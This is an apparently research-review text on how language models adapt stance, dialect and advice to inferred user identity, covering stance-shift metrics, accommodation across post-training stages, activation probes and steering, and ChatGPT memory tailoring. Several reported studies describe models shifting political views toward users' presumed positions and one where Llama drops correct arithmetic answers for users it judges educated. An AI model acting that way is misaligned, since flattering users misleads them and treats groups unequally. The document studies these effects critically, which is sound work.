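The basic measure is the mean stance with the cue minus the mean stance without it, for the same question. Directional susceptibility is the difference between the shifts under two opposite cues. In the invented scores below, −10 means completely against the rent cap and +10 means completely in favour.

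| Model | No cue | Tenant asks | Landlord asks | Shift for tenant | Shift for landlord | Directional susceptibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +4 | −2 | +3 | −3 | 6 |
| B | +3 | +4 | −2 | +1 | −5 | 6 |
| C | +1 | +3 | +3 | +2 | +2 | 0 |
| D | +1 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1 | −3 |

Model A moves equally far toward each user's presumed view. Model B gives the tenant and the landlord the same answers as model A does, but nearly all of its movement is toward the landlord. Model C becomes more favourable to the cap whoever introduces themselves, so it has no directional susceptibility. Model D moves away from both users' presumed views, so its score is negative. This divergence also happens in real models. Fu and colleagues measured a score of −5.2 for Kimi K2.5 when users stated their opinions, with positions rated from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right). The model leaned left when users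 argued for the right, and right when they argued for the left. With identity cues, it scored +15.8.

Averaging the sizes of the shifts while ignoring their signs would be misleading. Model C would seem more susceptible than model D (2 points against 1.5), even though model C treats both users alike. Random variation between replies would also look like an effect of the cue, so each mean needs to come from repeated answers. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) recommends dozens.

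Directional susceptibility doesn't depend on the score without a cue, which cancels out to leave the tenant's score minus the landlord's. This is useful because a prompt without a cue is not necessarily neutral. When Törnberg and Schimmel left out any description of the user, the models still predicted 75% of the time that the user wanted the Democratic answer. Such a model may hardly move for a progressive because it already answers as if a progressive were asking, or because it has little room left to move on the scale. Either would produce model B's lopsided pattern. Törnberg and Schimmel found the same pattern, with much larger shifts for conservatives.

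Another introduction had no political content; the user claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI. The share of answers closer to Democrats' answers changed by no more than five percentage points. A general reaction to introductions, like model C's, therefore cannot explain the much larger shifts for conservatives.

### Hard cases

Suppose a Catholic asks what the Church teaches about contraception. An accurate answer would be the same for an atheist, so it involves no value shift. The model would be shifting its values if it endorsed the teaching to the Catholic but not to the atheist. Similarly, giving meatless recipes to a vegetarian who asks for dinner ideas expresses no view on whether eating meat is wrong. To find out whether the model's view depends on the user, a researcher would have to ask it directly whether eating meat is wrong, once as a vegetarian and once as someone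 who eats meat.

Törnberg and Schimmel's prompt, "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question," is harder to classify. It asks for the model's own position, so a changed answer fits the definition. But a model might take the opening phrase as an instruction to answer like a conservative. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that this probably contributes, but argue that it cannot be the whole explanation, partly because the models furthest to the left without a cue moved furthest to the right. Models following that instruction would show the same pattern, since those that start further left have further to move. Their other evidence, that models expect a Democratic answer when the prompt has no cue, comes from a prompt without the opening phrase, so it doesn't show how models interpret that phrase. A cleaner test would mention the user's politics in passing, well before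 the question.

Finally, a model may give two users the same conclusion but different arguments. It might tell both the tenant and the landlord that the cap is a mistake, warning her that owners may sell and him that repairs may become unaffordable. Its stance on the cap would be the same, but values also include priorities, and these would differ if it told her that a secure home matters most and him that property rights do. A score for support of the cap would not reflect this difference, so researchers would have to ask about priorities separately.

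### What questionnaires miss

Many studies measure stance with multiple-choice questionnaires. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) showed how much the format can affect the answer. The Political Compass Test has no neutral option, and 10 of the 12 earlier studies they reviewed used prompts meant to make the model choose a side. When Röttger and colleagues listed the options without this pressure, even the most compliant of their ten models failed to pick one about a quarter of the time, and four models never picked one. In a sample of the responses that picked no option, 63% gave arguments for both sides.

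Röttger and colleagues then had two models, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B, write free text such as a blog post, still with an instruction to take a clear stance. On about a third of the 62 statements, the models mostly agreed in multiple choice but mostly disagreed in free text. No statement changed in the other direction, so part of the cause may be a tendency to agree with whatever the test puts forward. Small changes in wording also affected the answers. GPT-3.5 agreed that sex outside marriage is usually immoral when asked for its "thoughts" but disagreed when asked for its "view". Free-text answers were only slightly more stable than multiple-choice ones, and the researchers advise others to limit their claims to the setting they tested.

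Those models are now old, but later studies still find that results depend on the method. Libovický compared Mistral 7B's answers with those of Americans in the World Values Survey. When the model reasoned first and he sampled its answers at random, it differed from Americans about as much as one Western country differs from another. When it reasoned first but always chose the most likely next word, it differed from Americans more than Iran does. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) found that role-played scenarios bring out more strongly expressed values than direct political questions do. Researchers disagree about the direction of such effects, according to the review in *GYROval* (2026), and some find multiple-choice and open answers fairly consistent. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested seven recent models and found a moderate correlation of 0.58 between the two formats, with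 a model's answers falling on the same side of an issue in both formats 71% of the time.

A value shift is a difference between two answers, so a constant habit of agreeing would mostly cancel out, but refusals would not. In Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' study, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a usable rating for only 59% of the prompts with a biography, and it failed to give one more often when the user was conservative. They left the model out of that analysis because averaging the remaining answers would have hidden this difference in treatment.

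They also tested the biographies only in multiple choice, so it is unclear whether the same biographies would shift a longer reply. Fu and colleagues collected open-ended replies but had to rely on other models to score them. On 100 replies to users who had given both an identity and an opinion, these scores correlated with human ratings at 0.63.

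## Style matching before and after post-training

Style is easier to measure than stance, because a program can count words and spellings without judging which side a reply takes. Style matching also allows a first test of two explanations. Priming predicts that matching is already strong in base models, while an approval motive predicts that it grows with preference optimization.

### Continuing other people's conversations

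Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had sixteen models take over one side of a conversation between two people. They used four sizes each of Gemma 3 and Llama 3, from 1 to 70 billion parameters, in base and instruction-tuned versions. The conversations came from everyday dialogues, film scripts and NPR radio interviews. Each model read at least five turns and wrote the next one, which the researchers compared with the person's actual reply and with a random line from the same collection. These comparisons indicate how much style matching is normal at that point in the conversation and how much arises by chance.

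Their style-matching score for a feature is

1 − |a − b| / (a + b),

where a and b are the amounts of the feature in the reply and in the turn before it. If articles make up 6% of one and 10% of the other, the score is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75. They averaged this score over nine classes of function words, such as articles, pronouns and conjunctions, which people choose with little thought. They also measured the share of words in the reply that were new and the overlap in proper nouns. The results for the largest models on the everyday dialogues were:

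| Source of the reply | Function-word match | Share of new words | Proper-noun overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.538 | 0.757 | 0.015 |
| Random line | 0.505 | 0.789 | 0.001 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, base | 0.571 | 0.676 | 0.017 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, instruction-tuned | 0.528 | 0.730 | 0.039 |
| Gemma 3 27B, base | 0.566 | 0.687 | 0.020 |
| Gemma 3 27B, instruction-tuned | 0.493 | 0.761 | 0.067 |

Both base models over-converge, meaning they match the previous turn more than a person did in the same place. Across all models and collections, replies reused significantly more of the previous turn's words than human replies did in 79% of cases. The instruction-tuned versions are closer to the human level or below it, and Gemma's function words match the previous turn less well than those of a random line.

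The decline depends on the feature and the setting. In all 24 comparisons (eight pairs of models on three collections), the instruction-tuned version used more new words than its base version. It also matched function words less in every comparison on everyday and film dialogues, but in the radio interviews seven of the eight tuned models matched them slightly more. Instruction tuning increased the repetition of proper nouns in all 24 comparisons, however, and on everyday and film dialogues the tuned models repeated them far more than people did. The scores for matching turn length are less reliable, because the published values for film and radio are identical to five decimal places, which looks like a copying error.

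A model can adjust to its partner and still get a low function-word score. Blevins and colleagues found that the largest instruction-tuned Gemma used conjunctions more often than either the human speakers or its own base version. A model with that habit will match a short, plain turn poorly. Rarely using a type of word inflates the score instead. The largest base Llama used few quantifiers (words like "some" and "many") whatever came before, and since most turns contain none, it seemed to match them well.

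On most measures in the experiment, a base model's first turn resembled the earlier turns of the person it had replaced more than those of the other speaker, as a real person's would. This complicates the idea that base models simply echo the latest turn, because the model was continuing a character as well as responding to a partner. Blevins and colleagues attribute the style matching to pretraining on whole documents, often by a single author, which rewards consistency with the preceding text. Their comparison cannot show which stage of post-training reduced the matching, because they tested only base models and finished ones.

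### One request in several Englishes

Kou and colleagues tested every stage. They wrote 287 first-person requests, such as pleas for advice or for help with a creative task. They then had a program rewrite each request, without changing its content, in six varieties of English: British English, Australian English, African American English, Appalachian English, Nigerian Pidgin and Singlish (the colloquial English of Singapore). One request mentions a sister "who keep dragging me to the movies" and asks whether "y'all" have any tips, while the Standard American English version uses "keeps" and "you". They also included informal and formal versions in Standard English.

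Ten open model lines answered these requests at each published stage. To avoid rewarding mere copying, Kou and colleagues ignored quotations and any run of four words that also appeared in the request. In the rest of the reply, they divided the number of dialect features by the number of places where a feature either occurred or could have occurred. This gives a density D. Their convergence ratio is

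(D of replies to dialect requests − D of replies to standard requests) / (D of dialect requests − D of standard requests).

Suppose the dialect requests have a density of 0.50 and the standard ones 0. If the replies to them have densities of 0.05 and 0, the ratio is 0.10, so the replies differ a tenth as much as the requests do. Subtracting the density of the replies to standard requests removes the effect of any dialect-like features the model uses with everyone. Spelling offers too few opportunities for this method, so the researchers counted spelling features per 100 words instead.

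OLMo 2 7B matched British spelling at a ratio of 0.171 as a base model, 0.120 after SFT, 0.058 after DPO and 0.060 after RLVR, the final stage. The fall from base to SFT is less certain than the fall from SFT to DPO, because the base model scored only 0.136 when it continued the request as plain text. Spelling matching fell from base to SFT under all three prompt frames in only three of six model lines. From SFT to DPO, where the frame stays the same, matching of British spelling fell in nine of the ten lines and matching of informality fell in all ten. Matching of formality did not follow this pattern, and OLMo 2 7B still matched formal requests at 0.141 after DPO.

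The models rarely matched dialect grammar even before post-training. As a base model continuing plain text, OLMo 2 7B scored 0.022 for African American English and 0.051 for Singlish, and both scores fell to almost zero after SFT. These requests are artificial, however, and the results on real writing were less clear. On 225 tweets in African American English, paired with human translations into Standard English, the base model scored between 0.003 and 0.150 depending on the frame, so its starting level is much less certain than the 0.009 it scored after DPO.

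OLMo 2 7B could still write dialect after post-training. When Kou and colleagues told it to reply in African American English, it used the variety's features at 57% of the rate in authentic text, compared with about 1% by default. A general instruction to match the user's style had much less effect, raising the convergence ratio from 0.058 to 0.104 for British spelling but only from 0.001 to 0.003 for African American English.

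### The same replies, a selective update

Dialect replies may be so improbable that two users both receive Standard English even if training has pushed the model toward dialect for one and away from it for the other. Kou and colleagues therefore also examined how each training stage changed the probabilities of two prepared replies with the same content, one in the user's variety and the other in Standard English.

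Let g(y | x) be the change in log π(y | x) from one stage to the next, divided by the number of tokens in the reply y. The matching bonus is

[g(matched | dialect request) − g(standard | dialect request)] − [g(matched | standard request) − g(standard | standard request)].

The first bracket measures how much training favoured the matched reply when the user speaks a dialect, and the second measures the same thing when the user speaks Standard English. If training made dialect less likely by the same amount for everyone, the brackets would cancel and the bonus would be zero. A negative bonus means that training moved the model away from dialect more strongly for users who write in dialect than for users who write in Standard English.

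The bonus for African American English at the DPO stage was negative in nine of the ten lines, including OLMo 2 7B (−0.018). That model's bonus for British spelling was 0.002, too small to distinguish from zero. The selectivity in this case comes from moving away from African American English, with little sign of movement toward British spelling.

The comparison needs an adjustment because a training step that raises the probability of all improbable replies will raise that of dialect replies most. This happened in OLMo 2 32B, where DPO appeared to favour matching every variety, especially Singlish. After adjusting for each reply's initial probability and length, Kou and colleagues found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching African American English and Singlish in all ten lines. The average difference was 0.020 per token on the log scale, or about 2%, which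 would compound to a factor of about seven over a 100-token reply.

Both SFT and DPO contribute to this preference. In OLMo 2 7B, the unadjusted difference was larger for SFT (0.032) than for DPO (0.014). The preference data contains little that would teach it directly. Fewer than 1% of the prompts triggered the dialect detectors, many of those hits were false, and the chosen and rejected replies to such prompts contained nearly the same amount of dialect. General training toward polished prose could produce the preference as a side effect.

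The researchers also added the adjusted test after registering their plan. The registered test gave a positive result in nine of the ten lines, but the confidence interval excluded zero in only two. The comparison also sets two kinds of spelling against grammar and vocabulary, so models might treat the varieties differently because spelling is easier to adapt, regardless of the varieties' social prestige.

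### Predictions that failed

Kou and colleagues had expected preference optimization to make models selectively snobbish, matching prestigious forms and informal Standard English while refusing stigmatized dialects. Several of their registered predictions did not hold:

| Prediction | Result |
|---|---|
| The gap between matching of prestigious or standard forms and matching of stigmatized varieties grows most at DPO | The gap shrank between the first published stage and DPO in all ten lines |
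| Post-trained models still match informal Standard English | This matching also fell close to zero |
| Dialect users get more formal replies than equally informal users of Standard English | After DPO, replies were slightly less formal in 19 of 24 comparisons |
| Asked for a stigmatized dialect, models produce most of its features at half the authentic rate or more | No model met the target after a correction for detector errors |
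| Matching rises steadily as developers add preference pairs that reward it | It rose only at a dose the researchers added later |

Post-training lowered the amount of matching, but the order of the varieties was already present in the base model. The researchers had used studies of social attitudes to rank the varieties by prestige, with British English at the top, Australian English in the middle and the other four at the bottom. In OLMo 2 7B, the correlation between this ranking and the convergence ratios was 0.778 in the base version and 0.845 after DPO, where 1 is perfect agreement.

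### Teaching a model to match

To test whether preference data could reverse the decline, Kou and colleagues repeated DPO on OLMo 2 1B with extra pairs in which a dialect reply was preferred to a standard one. Adding up to 20,000 pairs made no detectable difference. With 60,000, a third of all the data, the convergence ratio rose by 0.043 on average for features that the extra pairs had not contained. But the model also began to use dialect with people who wrote Standard English, and in one run its Singlish replies used the trained features at more than nine times the user's rate, a pattern known in accommodation theory as over-accommodation.

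Their remedy, calibrated accommodation pairs, combines three kinds of comparison:

- For a dialect user, a reply with roughly the user's own amount of dialect beats a standard reply.
- For the same user, that reply also beats one with dialect in every sentence.
- For a user of Standard English, a standard reply beats one full of dialect.

With these pairs, the convergence ratio on untrained features rose by 0.173 over a control. It also rose by 0.150 on Nigerian Pidgin and Appalachian English, which the pairs did not include. Replies to Standard English users gained only 0.001 dialect features per 100 words, compared with 0.560 with the one-sided pairs.

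The method still failed three of the five criteria set in advance. Replies in African American English had only 17% of the user's dialect density, the model did not follow changes in that density well enough, and it kept some dialect when users explicitly asked for Standard English. On a larger model, Qwen3 8B, the gain was 0.017, just below the required 0.02.

Training without the pairs that penalize excessive dialect raised the ratio by 0.583, but the model then used about seven dialect features per 100 words even when asked for Standard English. Training without the pairs for users of Standard English barely increased matching. Supervised fine-tuning on the matching replies had no effect, but the ordinary DPO that followed may have undone what the model had learned.

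Preference optimization can therefore teach a model to adapt to the person asking, and the model can generalize this behavior beyond its training examples. The method reduces style matching when trained on the usual preference data but increases it when trained on different data.

### Real conversations

Studies of deployed chatbots seem to contradict the decline. In *Accommodation Goes Both Ways*, Blevins (2026) analysed GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 conversations in eight languages from WildChat, a public collection of real ChatGPT transcripts. Her measure is the probability that a reply contains a feature when the user's message does, minus the overall probability that a reply contains it. If 50% of all replies contained a negation, but 71% of replies to messages with a negation did, the score would be 0.21.

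In English, ChatGPT scored 0.068 for matching its users' function words, and users scored 0.035 for matching ChatGPT's. For common nouns, the scores were 0.442 and 0.141. In conversations between people, scores ranged from 0.020 to 0.036 for function words and from 0.103 to 0.132 for nouns. Users therefore matched ChatGPT about as much as people match each other, while ChatGPT matched its users much more. ChatGPT matched more than its users did in all eight languages. Part of the gap in nouns may come from ChatGPT's role in answering questions, since an answer to a question about a budget will probably use the word "budget". Blevins tried to limit this effect by choosing nouns that have synonyms, where language resources allowed.

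*Shared Meaning, Separate Styles*, by contrast, found that language diverged at a rate of about 57% in 148,484 conversations from mainland China and Hong Kong, while meaning converged at about 77%. *LLMs stick to the point, humans to style*, by Durandard, Dhawan and Poibeau, found a similar split in question-and-answer pairs. Models' answers were closer to the question in meaning than people's answers were, but further from it in style.

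Most of this disagreement comes from what the studies count and what they compare. Blevins compares a chatbot with people, while Kou and colleagues compare a model with its own earlier stages. Post-training can reduce matching and still leave it above the human level. The two style scores also treat a chatbot's usual style differently. In the experiment with film and radio dialogues, a chatbot that uses many conjunctions in every reply gets a lower similarity score when the user writes tersely. The WildChat measure subtracts the chatbot's usual rate, so it can still detect that the chatbot uses more conjunctions when the user does.

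The choice of feature matters even more. When Kou and colleagues applied the usual function-word scores to their own replies, the results differed by less than 0.04 between varieties and stages, so a study of function words alone would have missed the loss of British spelling. *Syntactic Complexity Convergence in Dialogue* (2026) reports no significant convergence between people and language models when both are compared on the same measure of sentence complexity, but clear convergence across different measures.

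A direct test of five chatbots fits this reading. In October 2026, Kou and colleagues sent 100 of their requests to Kimi K2.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.3, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None scored above 0.009 for African American English or above 0.053 for informality. So a chatbot can closely match a user's nouns and negations while still answering in its own standard register.

The instruction-tuned Gemma and Llama models matched function words about as much as humans do, or less, whereas ChatGPT scored about twice as high as its users. Differences in the models, the scoring and the tasks could each explain this discrepancy, and nobody has run the same measure on base and released versions in real conversations. Blevins says her results do not separate the effects of pretraining and post-training.

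### Which predictions survive

Base models, which have had no training on approval, reuse a partner's words more than people do, which fits the priming account. The account fits dialect less well, because simple priming should make a base model follow Singlish as readily as British spelling. The model may instead have learned from text in which people answer dialect with Standard English, or grammar may be harder to adapt than spelling. The timing of adaptation in real conversations is consistent with priming, but also with other explanations. Chen, Guan and Jeong (2026), in *Who Accommodates Whom?*, found that GPT-4o adjusted its function words strongly at the first turn and then levelled off, while users gradually moved toward its use of pronouns.

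Contrary to prediction, preference optimization on the usual training data does not make models match a user's style more. A narrower version of the prediction holds, since models do match more when trained on calibrated accommodation pairs, where the comparisons reward matching. The judges behind the usual data may have no preference for responses in the user's dialect.

The order of the varieties and the continued matching of formal requests give some support to the prestige explanation, but results from deployed chatbots weaken it. Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi matched Nigerian Pidgin more than British spelling, and the order would be reversed if prestige governed matching everywhere. Kimi scored 0.502 for Pidgin and 0.191 for British spelling.

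Maintenance best describes the open models after post-training, since they answer nearly everyone in the same standard style. This does not show that they have a settled identity, because training toward one typical form of good answer would also produce uniform replies, and the models drop that form when a user names another dialect.

### Why style does not settle values

None of these measures records which side a reply takes. The prepared replies used for the matching bonus have the same content by design, so the bonus doesn't measure whether a model changes its position. In the rent example, a model could use the same Standard English with both people and still support the cap when answering the tenant but oppose it when answering the landlord.

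Training can also affect style matching and agreement with users' opinions differently. Preference pairs that rarely contain dialect do little to train a model to match it, but the same pairs could still reward agreement. Repeated names rose after post-training while reused words fell overall, which shows that post-training can increase one kind of matching while reducing another.

Some evidence from real conversations suggests that style and moral content change separately. In *Talking Past the Machine*, Mitiaeva and Xiao (2026) compared 15,881 ChatGPT conversations with 10,784 conversations between people, combining shared vocabulary, function words, markers of politeness and emotional tone into one matching score. ChatGPT's score showed a modest tendency to fall as a conversation went on, falling in 56% of conversations and rising in 44%, while the strength of its moral language stayed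 almost flat. However, the strength of moral language does not measure stance, because a reply can invoke fairness just as strongly for a rent cap as against one.

Uniform style can hide a difference in treatment. Speakers of African American English and Standard English receive similar-looking replies, but the matching bonus shows that the model's probabilities still changed differently depending on the user's dialect. The dialect could also affect the content of the answers.

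## How a model infers who is speaking, and when it acts on the inference

Implicit personalization is when a model adapts its reply to characteristics that the user never stated. For example, if a user mentions a late rent payment or asks about a tenant's boiler, the model may infer that they are a landlord. For personalization to occur, the conversation has to leave information about the user in the model's internal state, and that information has to change the reply.

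Post-training could narrow the gap between the answers to the tenant and the landlord by weakening either step, and replies alone cannot show which.

### How researchers test each step

The simplest test of the first step is to ask the model who the user is. But a chat model may decline to answer, or may work out an answer only because someone asked. Researchers therefore also look inside the model, where each layer represents each token as a long list of numbers called activations. A linear probe gives every group g a score,

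w_g · h + b_g,

where h is the list of activations, and picks the group with the highest score. The weights w_g and the constant b_g come from training on conversations with users whose group the researchers know. Chen, Wu and colleagues, in *What Kind of User Are You?*, found directions of this kind for gender, age, education and socioeconomic status in several open chat models.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. To test whether it affects replies, researchers write dialogues that make the same request and differ only in the cues about the user. They can also use steering, which leaves the text alone and changes the activations, for example by adding a multiple of w_g.

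| Test | What it examines | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model about the user | The inference | The model may refuse, or infer only when asked |
| Probing the activations | The inference | The probe may detect the topic or the wording |
| Comparing replies to matched dialogues | Both steps together | The cue may also change the subject |
| Steering the activations | The effect on the reply | The change may disturb other information |

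An informal post, *Llama will abandon a correct answer if it thinks you’re educated*, is an example of the last test. Llama 2 13B Chat almost always gave up a correct arithmetic answer under pressure when its internal state indicated an educated user, and usually kept it when that state indicated an uneducated one. This fits the prediction that models move further toward high-status users. But the model is old, and the test concerned arithmetic, not a contested question.

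### Inferences from food and hobbies

*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) combines several of these methods in 14,000 artificial conversations with Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B. Each opens with an introduction that either states the user's age, gender, race or socioeconomic status, or reveals none of these. Six requests follow, about food, drinks, hobbies or character traits. Some conversations mention only neutral things, such as bread, while others mention things stereotypically associated with a group, such as miso soup with Asian people.

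When users asked directly about a characteristic they hadn't stated, such as "What is my race?", the models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of replies across all the characteristics. But after a conversation full of stereotypically Asian interests, the probe of Gemma's activations classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, compared with 7.4% after a neutral conversation. For Llama, the figures were 24.6% and zero. The inference sometimes showed in replies to indirect requests. When a user with such interests asked for a story about attending a festival "from my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

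Users could not always correct the inference by saying who they were. When users said they were white or non-binary and then mentioned interests stereotypical of another group, the probe on Gemma predicted the stereotyped group 56% to 74% of the time and the stated group 24% to 39%. Steering the model toward the stated group largely corrected this. For users who had not stated a group, steering toward "no information" made replies to indirect requests mention the stereotyped group even more often.

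The probes have limits of their own. After neutral conversations, those for age tended to classify the users of Llama and Gemma as children, which nothing in the text supported. A probe may also score well by detecting words about soup, which the model must represent anyway in order to answer. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore compares each probe with a floor, the score that simple features of the input already achieve, and a ceiling, the best score that the whole input allows:

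(probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor is 0.80 and the ceiling is 0.90, a probe that scores 0.82 recovers only a fifth of what the model could have added, despite its high score. Garg applied this idea to earlier probes by Chen and colleagues and found that the wording of the conversations predicted users' characteristics almost as well as the probes did. The probes' accuracy alone therefore cannot establish that a model has a separate representation of its user.

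### Real conversations give less away

Probes trained on artificial cues also work poorly on ordinary conversations. In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how well probes could predict a model's multiple-choice answers about the user, whether or not those answers were true. On Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on prompts that stated or strongly implied who the user was scored 0.99 out of 1 on similar prompts. On natural conversations they scored 0.43, compared with 0.70 for probes trained on such conversations.

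Holmov and colleagues' own method compresses a conversation into 128 numbers and inserts them into a second copy of the model, which is not given the conversation. Training adjusts the compression and the insertion until the copy gives the same answers about the user as the original. Editing the inserted information then flipped Llama's answer about a chosen characteristic 78% of the time, compared with 21% for ordinary steering and 13% for a random change. But the edits also flipped answers about other characteristics 37% of the time. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing the user's inferred intent changed whether a model refused the same harmful request. This is evidence that an inference about the user can affect behaviour, at least on safety.

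Demographic inferences seem to matter much less in practice. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 real conversations with people who had reported their own characteristics. They gave 7,481 of these conversations to Kimi K2.6, a large reasoning model, and asked it to identify seven characteristics of each user. It did better than always naming the most common group for only two of them, gender and English proficiency.

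The researchers then added questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics to the conversations and gave them to Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B. Where salary advice differed significantly between groups, the two groups furthest apart differed by $342 on average. In the other subjects, the average gap was between 0.7 and 2.2 percentage points. But individual conversations could differ by as much as $20,000 or 50 percentage points.

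Most of the predictable variation came from the topic of the earlier conversation. People who had discussed luxury travel received higher salary recommendations, and those who had discussed job searches received lower ones. On political questions, earlier talk of racism or LGBTQ+ people led to more liberal answers, and talk of pets or immigration policy led to more conservative ones. Priming alone could produce these shifts, but they can still lead to different advice for different groups. For example, younger people discuss job searches more often, which helps explain why their recommended salaries were slightly lower.

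Politics may be easier to infer than other characteristics. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) tested two models on posts from Debate.org and Reddit, and both reliably identified the writers' political alignment, even from discussions that were not explicitly political. A model might therefore infer a user's politics from a conversation about something else.

### From a cue to a list of films

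Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, traced a cue's effect from a model's activations to its reply. They used GPT-4o to write matched pairs of five-turn dialogues, each ending with a request for five films. In one version, each user turn contained a cue, such as a Kwanzaa celebration, the slang phrase "no cap" or a question about playground games. The other version had neutral phrases in the same places. They tested five chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on nine kinds of cue to race, gender or age, with 50 pairs for each.

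The researchers measured how much the plots of the recommended films differed between the two versions, and the share of those films that GPT-4o associated with the cued group. Depending on the model, between four and seven of the nine kinds of cue changed the recommendations significantly. Cues that the user was Black and cues that the user was a child had a significant effect in all five models, while cues that the user was white had none in any model.

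To find the corresponding internal signal, Yan and colleagues took the activations at the end of the request, h, and calculated

‖h(cued) − h(neutral)‖ / ‖h(request alone)‖,

where ‖ ‖ is the length of the vector. They averaged this over the layers that carried the cue's effect. In dialogues where the signal was larger, the films usually changed more. The correlation reached 0.87 for Asian cues in Llama 3 8B, and was much weaker for cues that barely affected the recommendations.

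The correlation does not show that the signal causes the change, so they also removed it. If v is the average direction of the difference for one characteristic, scaled to length 1, the edited activations are

h′ = h − α (v · h) v.

Setting α to 1 removes the component along that direction exactly, and larger values reverse its sign. In Qwen3 8B dialogues with cues to both race and age, editing the race direction with α = 5 lowered the share of films associated with the cued race by 12.8 percentage points. Editing a random direction changed it by 0.1 points. On the plot-based measure, the edit was up to 9.2 times as effective in this model as an instruction to ignore demographics.

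The edit was less reliable at separating one characteristic from another. In Mistral 7B, removing the gender direction reduced gender-associated films by 16.9 points and left race-associated films almost unchanged, but in Qwen3 8B the associations with race and age fell together. Removing an age direction could also prevent useful adaptation, such as recommending suitable films for a child.

Yan and colleagues do not claim that the models first infer an identity and then act on it. Kwanzaa is both a topic and a cue to identity, and the internal signal may represent either. They tested no base models, so their results cannot show whether post-training strengthened the signal.

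Other experiments suggest that a model's ability to recognize demographics can be separate from how it uses them. Shan and Mueller (2025), in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, switched off selected internal features of Gemma 2 9B. This reduced the model's racial and gender stereotypes about professions without making it worse at recognizing demographics from names. Ambilduke, Brun and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Without Stereotyping*, tested eight models that listen to recordings. The models often recognized the speaker's age or gender, but most failed to adapt properly when the speaker asked them to. Yet they gave stereotypical responses to women and elderly people when nobody had requested adaptation. Much of this persisted when a transcript replaced the recording, so it probably came from the underlying language model.

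### ChatGPT's memory of a user's politics

A product can carry an inference about the user into later conversations. In *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?*, Karadal and Keküllüoğlu (2025) gave ChatGPT (running GPT-4o) four opinions typical of either Republican or Democratic voters, on guns, abortion, vaccination and diversity programmes. None of the opinions mentioned a party. For each persona, they made one version with custom instructions, where users describe themselves, and another with memory, which stores details from earlier chats. A fifth version had no information about the user. They then asked eight questions in new chats, on subjects such as the world's biggest problems and the effects of immigration.

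The stored opinions did not concern these questions, so they worked like identity cues. When the researchers asked for three ways to improve America, the Republican version with custom instructions recommended securing the border, local school choice and term limits for Congress, among other measures. The Democratic version recommended fairer school funding, electoral reform and clean energy. None of the stored opinions mentioned immigration, so ChatGPT had inferred a wider political outlook from a few opinions. Questions with more factual answers produced smaller differences. All versions described similar effects of climate change, and all described voter registration as necessary, although the Republican ones left out problems with the current system.

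Karadal and Keküllüoğlu also measured Jaccard similarity, the number of distinct words that two answers share divided by the number that appear in either. These are the averages over the questions:

| Versions compared | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Democratic (custom instructions) and no information | 0.32 |
| Democratic (memory) and no information | 0.31 |
| Democratic, memory and custom instructions | 0.30 |
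| Republican (custom instructions) and no information | 0.26 |
| Republican (memory) and no information | 0.25 |
| Republican and Democratic, both with memory | 0.24 |
| Republican and Democratic, both with custom instructions | 0.24 |
| Republican, memory and custom instructions | 0.23 |

The default answers were closest to the Democratic ones, which is consistent with other evidence that ChatGPT leans left. But answers from the two Republican versions shared no more words than answers from a Republican and a Democratic version. Word overlap therefore cannot separate the effect of politics from ordinary variation in phrasing, especially since the researchers asked each version most questions only once. The case for political adaptation depends on their reading of a few dozen answers.

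The comparison between the memory versions was also uneven. ChatGPT stored support for diversity programmes after a single message in the Democratic account, but in the Republican account it argued back and stored opposition to them only when the researchers told it to remember, after 20 messages. The custom instructions raise a different doubt, because ChatGPT could reasonably treat a self-description in that box as a request for tailored answers.

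### A large gap in inferred income, a small gap in advice

A model may infer something about a user, have an opportunity to use it, and still give everyone the same answer. A follow-up to the LessWrong post *what gives you away how llms form opinions of you* tested this in August 2026 with GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 5. The tester invented two users who never stated their class. One talked about Aspen and boarding school, and the other about double shifts and a flat that was hard to heat. Both then asked the same question about what salary to request. The tester waited until afterwards to ask the model what the user already earned.

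Gemini estimated the first user's income at roughly $800,000 to $1 million and the second's at $85,000, but its salary advice differed by about 2%, at about $147,500 and $145,000 respectively. Claude followed the same general pattern. GPT declined to estimate an income but identified Aspen and boarding school as cues.

Names similarly affected some tasks but not others. In invented stories, a character called José earned about $42,000 and one called Wei about $111,000, but when users with those names asked for help with a budget, the models assumed $4,000 a month for both. Book and travel recommendations varied more with cues about the user. Models were more likely to recommend romances when a request began with "hii" and included a smiling emoji, and science fiction and thrillers when the request was blunt. When asked later, the model described the first user as probably a woman. Travel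 advice also included more about safety and wellness for feminine-seeming users, and more about adventure and nightlife for masculine-seeming ones.

The tester interprets this as post-training leaving these associations in place but changing when they may influence a reply. On this view, the models use them when doing so would look like a service, but not when it would look like discrimination. In small open models, by contrast, steering toward a higher socioeconomic status had raised recommended salaries by 141%.

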